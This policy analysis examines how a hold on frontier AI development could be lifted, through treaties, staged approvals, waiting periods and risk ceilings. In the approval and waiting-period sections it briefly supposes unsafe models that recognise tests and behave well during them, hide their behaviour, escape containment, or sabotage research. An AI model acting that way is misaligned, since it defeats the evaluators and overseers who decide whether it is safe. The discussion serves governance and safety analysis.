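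Guo's response does not show that China rejects all limits, because he was answering a proposal that combined restraint with measures to keep his country behind, which few governments would welcome. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

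The two governments have since taken small steps. ABC News' *China and US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November they agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. An incident channel would be useful during a hold, but to share a ceiling on AI capability, the two governments would have to agree on how to define what lies above it, and their leaders have not yet done so.

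### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

A paper by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes a full draft of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

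An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would monitor chips and training and could propose new limits, but either council member could veto them. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could ignore.

The limits could therefore rise if the technical body proposed a higher number and neither country vetoed it, or if the two countries amended the treaty. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions: a research field that had solved alignment problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the next systems. They leave the details open to debate. The treaty's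 articles on amendment and duration include none of these conditions and don't assign anyone to certify that they have been met.

The draft has vetoes but no standard of proof. American and Chinese leaders could agree to end the hold without any evidence that superintelligence was safe, and either government could keep the hold in place even if every scientist in the world thought it was safe. Scher and colleagues reasonably defend the small council as flexible and realistic about who holds power, but they could keep it and still require it to publish a scientific assessment before voting.

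The danger could also grow during a deadlock. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power developers need by a factor of three each year, the rate the draft cites, then after five years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computing power when the treaty began. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and a country that preferred the looser limit could withhold its consent. The draft tries to avoid the problem by banning research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find that research much harder to police than large clusters of chips.

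A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could use sabotage or military force if it then tried to build superintelligence. Those terms might deter a small country. The United States and China seem very unlikely to give up their chips before leaving, and the draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

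### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a long scenario from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a different route. Its recommended course is called Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, presents it as a proposal, not a prediction.

Plan A includes more than one restart. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world would first stop all new training runs while governments negotiated. Training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. *Agreements Have a Clock* places a deal between the United States and China in 2029, a pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

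The early halt would end once governments had a system for monitoring each other, much as the American pause on virus research ended once officials had a review process. The 2040 restart is harder to decide, because it would let developers build systems more capable than any human expert, and someone would have to judge whether alignment research was good enough.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, and there would be no global regulator, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If one country disliked another's research, they would talk and "perhaps agree to ban it". A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no decision procedures, though the scenario includes a consortium of countries that tries to steer AI progress. One reader of the critique doubts that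 democracies other than the United States would have any real say in the consortium, since China would not accept the possibility of being outvoted.

The objection is strong. Openness would help countries see the same evidence, but they would still need a way to decide what to do when they disagreed about it.

The plan does give each side an informal veto. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers before the other could seize them. A government that thought the 2040 restart was reckless could threaten to trigger this by leaving the deal. But carrying out the threat would also destroy much of its own investment, so the other side may not believe it, especially in a dispute over whether a risk was 1% or 3%.

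The AI Futures Project argues against a complete stop like the one Scher and colleagues want, mainly because it thinks treaties do not last. It thinks even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race, so it prefers to resume earlier, under good conditions. The risk of collapse is a good reason to plan how a hold will end before it begins. It is also a reason to worry about Plan A, which depends on a treaty too.

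Existing treaties offer few models for ending a hold. Finke surveyed a range of agreements, including ones on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with what happens when one member wants to leave. He recommends that the signatories create a new organisation at the start and give it a fixed period to write the conditions for relaxing the limits. That would avoid a premature test like the one Congress wrote for food additives. But it would also postpone the hardest argument until after governments had signed, and they might then find they had never agreed on what the hold was for.

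### The whaling moratorium

Members of the International Whaling Commission made this mistake in 1982. They voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and supporters of the ban had 78%. The new rule required the commission to review the ban using the best scientific advice, assess its effects by 1990, and "consider modification" of it.

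The commission's scientific committee then spent years developing a safer way to set catch limits. Its method needed only past catches, estimates of how many whales remained, and the uncertainty in those estimates. It allowed no hunting of any population below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations over 100 simulated years, including cases in which the data were badly wrong.

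The committee recommended the method unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but refused to use it until members had also agreed on inspectors, observers and other ways to enforce the limits. Those talks had broken down by 2006.

That year, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

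Whaling countries argue that the ban was temporary, that the scientists did what the commission had asked, and that their opponents then found new conditions because they opposed whaling altogether. Supporters of the ban reply that a formula for a safe catch does not make whalers obey it. They had good evidence, because Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them. Supporters can also point out that the commission had promised only to consider a change.

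Both accounts are partly right. The demand for inspectors was reasonable, and the text did not require anyone to lift the ban. But some governments, including Australia's, opposed commercial whaling on any terms, so no inspection scheme would have won their votes. They were entitled to that view, but members should have made clear in the 1982 rule whether they were protecting whale numbers or ending commercial whaling permanently.

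An AI treaty could have the same problem. Some supporters of a hold want time for safety research, while others would prefer that nobody ever built superintelligence. Both groups could sign a text that calls for review in light of the best science, and they would discover their disagreement only when scientists reported that the safety research had succeeded. The drafters should decide in advance whether a scientific finding obliges governments to end the hold or merely allows them to vote on ending it.

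The voting rule also involves a trade-off. The three-quarters rule let a minority keep the whaling ban after the scientists had produced their method. Under a simple majority, a one-vote margin would have ended the ban in 2006, and another could have restored it the following year. Restoring a hold on AI after a year might be too late, because developers could have built something irreversible in the meantime.

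Japan's departure did limited damage to the other members. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left, and whales elsewhere kept their protection. If the United States or China left an AI hold, the other would probably follow, and the hold would end for everyone. Japan also stayed for more than 30 years after the ban took effect, but a government that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence would not wait nearly that long.

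## How could the decision be divided among several bodies?

Developers, evaluators, elected governments and international bodies each lack something that a good decision to end a hold would need.

| Authority | Information | Independence | Legal power | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, including logs and training records | Low, because they profit from resuming | Over their own work only | Days | They loosen their conditions when rivals catch up |
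| National institutes and independent evaluators | Good where companies cooperate or the law compels them | Depends on who appoints, pays and admits them | Little or none at present | Weeks or months | They report a danger that nobody has to act on |
| Legislatures and elected governments | Second-hand | Exposed to lobbying and elections | Over every developer in the country | Days for an executive order, often years for a law | Deadlock, or a deal that ignores the evidence |
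| International bodies | As good as their inspectors | No single country controls them, but governments choose the members | None yet | Years | One government blocks a decision for its own reasons |

One body can often supply what another lacks. A developer can stop quickly, partly because, as Irving points out, it can define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects. It can't make its competitors stop, but a government can.

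More funding would strengthen some of these bodies. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the US institute (formerly CAISI) at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

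### Requiring two approvals

Suppose two bodies review every application to resume, and each independently approves 10% of unsafe systems and refuses 20% of safe ones. As with two governments sharing a hold, the two bodies together approve 1% of unsafe systems if both must agree and 19% if either approval is enough. But requiring both approvals also means refusing 36% of safe systems, because a safe system passes both reviews only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If either approval is enough, they refuse only 4%.

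| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two can approve | 19% | 4% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Adding a third body and deciding by majority produces fewer false approvals and fewer false refusals than relying on one body. If safe and unsafe applications are equally common, requiring approval from both of two bodies is better than the majority rule only when a false approval does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false refusal. AI probably meets that condition. In the invented figures used earlier, a catastrophe is 500 times as bad as a year's delay, so approving a system with a 10% chance of causing one is 50 times as bad as a refusal that causes a year's delay.

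Requiring two approvals helps less when the bodies rely on the same evidence. Perhaps 5% of unsafe models recognise the standard tests and behave well during them, so both bodies approve them. If each body still approves 10% of unsafe models overall, and its other mistakes are independent, about 5.3% will get both approvals, rather than the 1% expected if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more bodies that use the same tests could not bring this below 5%.

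Shared pressure has a similar effect. If a president who wants work to resume pressures both bodies, and each one's false approval rate doubles to 20%, their joint rate quadruples to 4%. Each body may also become less careful because it counts on the other to catch mistakes. If each approved 32% of unsafe systems, the pair would approve about 10%, the same as one careful body.

Drafters should give the bodies different evidence and have them answer to different people. One team could attack the model while another studies the developer's logs and security. Neither should see the other's conclusions before writing its own.

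### Lifting a hold in stages

A plan can set different rules for pausing AI development and for continuing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. Moving to the next stage of development would require a safety case. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would decide whether to train new models or give existing ones wider permissions.

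A hold could end in similar stages. The developer might first train a stronger model in isolation, then use it only for safety research, then let it help build other models, and finally release it. If each of the first three stages had a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model, only 12.5% of dangerous models would reach release undetected. A model that deliberately hid its behaviour would be more likely to get through, and if a model escaped during the first stage, the later stages would be irrelevant.

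If the hold is lifted in stages, officials also need the power to reimpose it, and they should be able to do so on less evidence than the developer needed to get it lifted. Otherwise, as with the drug Makena, the company would keep its product in use at every stage while the regulator tried to prove harm. An order to stop should cover use of the model as well as further training, because the developer will still have whatever it has already built.

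Reviews at fixed dates may come too late. Leicht doubts that quarterly reports would be frequent enough in 2027, when much could go wrong between reports. The plan for a centralised project would also require reports when training passes set amounts of computing power or when someone detects a worrying ability. Those triggers would still work if progress suddenly sped up.

### Deadlines, appeals and shifting burdens

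A missed deadline can let the work go ahead, leave the hold in place, or change what each side has to prove. The US Federal Communications Commission has considered the last option. Under its plan, reported in Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*, local authorities would have 120 days to act on applications. After that, the commission would presume that they had "effectively prohibited" the service, and they would have to justify the delay.

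That may be a fair way to speed up broadband, but a backlog at an AI agency is not evidence of whether a model is safe. It would be better to pass a late decision to another official while the hold continues.

Appeals can change how many approvals a developer needs. If the developer can ask a second body to reconsider any refusal from scratch, and nobody can challenge an approval, it needs only one body's approval. The error rates are then 19% and 4%, even though the law seems to add a safeguard. If only approvals can be appealed, and someone always appeals, the developer needs both bodies' approval.

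This effect is smaller if a court checks the officials' reasons rather than deciding again whether the model is safe. Someone should also be able to appeal on the public's behalf. Many American states pay a consumer advocate to argue for customers when a utility wants to raise its prices, and a similar office could challenge a decision to end an AI hold.

Another option is to require the developer to make an initial case and then move the burden to the regulator. This is attractive because no developer can rule out dangers that nobody has described. But two burdens could move: the duty to produce arguments and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. American discrimination law moves only the first. Once an employee has shown basic signs of discrimination, the employer must give a legitimate reason for its decision, but the employee still has to persuade the court.

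The difference would be large for AI. In the earlier example, a legislature accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and assessors put the risk between 0.2% and 4%. If the whole burden of proof moved to the regulator, it could not prove that the risk was above 1%, and the hold would end. If only the duty to give reasons moved, the regulator would have to explain which scenario accounted for the 4%. The developer could then run tests aimed at that scenario, and the hold would continue unless the results brought the top of the range below 1%. Under this narrower shift, developers would know what they had to test and would not benefit from uncertainty about the risk.

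### Expiry dates

A hold that expires unless renewed may end by accident. If it needs renewing every year, and each vote has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to safety, the hold has about a 59% chance of surviving five votes. A hold that lasts until someone lifts it may continue out of neglect. If the legislature had only a 30% chance each year of getting round to lifting it after scientists had met the exit conditions, the average delay would be more than three years.

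The worry wolajacy raised about lost investment is a reason to want an end date that investors can plan around, though an open-ended hold is less worrying if Katja Grace is right that people would restart anyway. If politicians had to vote every year on whether to lift the hold, and it continued unless they voted to lift it, the vote would get their attention without the risk of the hold expiring by accident.

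A legislature could also limit how long officials may delay any capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that faces such a limit and must also restrict how much service customers lose. In the model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. Despite this large reduction, few people would want a law that required work to proceed on schedule with a 51% chance of catastrophe.

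### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a new model can be used to help improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay ASI.

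| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

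The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait. If new models double the speed of research every six months, a company limited to 60-day-old models still works at about 79% of full speed. If they double it every month, the company works at 25%. The wait therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest. Lifland and colleagues add that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

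A longer wait would also give people more time to find out whether a model is trying to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months, and Westover suggests six as a stopgap. For comparison, Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap on computing power for capability research to gain about a year.

Olle Häggström, a critic of Amodei's plan, thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond the company's control. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by at most 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that, because progress continues during the waits in their model.

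Häggström is right that 14 days is a very small slowdown, though it lets Anthropic practise the procedure. Even 60 days would fall well short of what Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock point out that in September he wrote of the benefits of "an extra year or two". The agency's power to lengthen the wait therefore matters more than the starting figure, which again raises the question of what evidence it would need to do so.

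annawang shows how several bodies could run a waiting period. A legislature sets its length. The developer starts the clock by filing a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. In an emergency the auditor can release one named model early, for example to counter another that is already doing damage, and a standards body or the legislature must then confirm or revoke that permission by a deadline. The developer makes the first judgment about whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and faces a penalty if it wrongly claims an exemption. The penalty would have to be large, because a false claim could be worth months of research.

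### A monthly ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues' best guess at an ideal system is one that limits risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, which the company would have to keep below a ceiling. The company could choose whether to do this by slowing down, improving its monitoring or switching to a safer but less efficient kind of model.

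Their example ceiling is roughly 1% a month for each company. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling would have about an 11.4% chance (1 − 0.99^12) of causing a catastrophe within a year. They assume three frontier companies, which together would have about a 30% chance. They admit that this is enormously high. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per hour of flight.

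They chose the figure by asking what the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China. In their example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and the ceiling lowers this to around 40%. They would tighten the ceiling if China also regulated its companies and relax it if China sped up. A legislature that started from what the public would accept would surely choose a much lower figure.

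A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach about 42% after 18 months and about 66% after three years. Slower development could raise the total if it meant more months at the ceiling. To keep the total below 1% over three years, each company's monthly limit would have to be about 1 in 10,700.

Averaging the assessors' estimates can also hide a large disagreement. If three assessors with equal weight estimate 0.2%, 0.3% and 2.5%, the average is 1%, although one of them thinks the company is far over the limit. That assessor may be an alarmist or may have found something the others missed. Officials should have to investigate a gap that large before relying on the average.

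Lifland and colleagues themselves have several doubts about the system. It needs competent assessors and accurate numbers, and they note that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A hostile government could punish a company it disliked by favouring high estimates, and nobody could prove the bias, whereas a cap on computing power applies to everyone equally. Companies might also keep each month's risk low while neglecting research whose benefits would take years to appear. And an assessment that covered only a company's own work could miss the danger of rivals stealing its models.

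The shortage of accurate estimates seems the most serious of these problems, because the ceiling is meaningless without them. A regulator could still require the estimates now, publish them with the assessors' reasons, and use simpler limits until the assessors have a track record.

### From application to decision

Suppose Congress has prohibited AI training above a set amount of computing power until officials lift the hold. The law caps the total chance of catastrophe from everything those officials permit at 1%. Congress could have let an agency choose that number. The bill would have been easier to pass, but unelected officials would have made the main political choice.

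On 1 March a developer applies to train one model with twice the permitted computing power. It submits a safety case, a security plan and a list of results that would make it stop. Applying to remove the ceiling entirely would save time later, but reviewers would have to judge models far beyond any they had tested.

The certifier, a public agency, has until 15 March to say whether anything is missing. It then assigns two evaluators at random and pays them from a levy on all developers. One attacks the developer's existing models and safeguards, while the other examines its logs and security and interviews its staff. They report separately on 15 July. A single team would be cheaper, and a shortage of experts might make it necessary, but the certifier would lose its best protection against a shared mistake.

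The certifier must name every remaining objection by 15 August. The developer then has a month to answer, and the certifier rules by 15 October. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the developer loses. The developer would win in that case if Congress had moved the whole burden of proof to the certifier at this point.

Along with its ruling, the certifier publishes an estimate of the remaining risk. If the top of the estimated range is 0.2%, five similar approvals would use up the 1% that Congress allowed. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the model is worth the risk, and must give reasons in writing. The secretary can veto a model the certifier passed but cannot approve one it failed. Removing the veto would mean fewer false refusals and less political influence, but no elected government would then have accepted the risk. Under a hold shared with China, approval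 would also need China's consent.

If the certifier or the secretary misses a deadline, the hold continues and a deputy has 15 days to decide. Training cannot start until 30 days after an approval, so that a public advocate can ask a court to review the approval. The developer can appeal a refusal on the same terms. If Congress had let training begin during an appeal, the model could have escaped before the court ruled.

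A developer that loses can apply again after six months with new evidence. At the error rates used earlier, 36% of safe applications would fail the first time but only about 13% would fail twice, if the mistakes were independent. An unsafe model would have about a 2% chance of being approved in two attempts. Unlimited attempts would keep raising that chance, so the law allows only two for each design.

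If the application succeeds, the developer may carry out one training run, with breaks for testing at set points. The certifier, the secretary or the developer's own safety staff can stop the run at any time. The developer must wait 90 days before using the finished model to help build another. The permission expires after a year while the hold on everything else continues, so the developer has to apply again for its next model. Officials could instead raise the ceiling for everyone after a few successful runs. That would spare other companies the expense of applying, but it would let a careless developer rely on evidence about a careful one.
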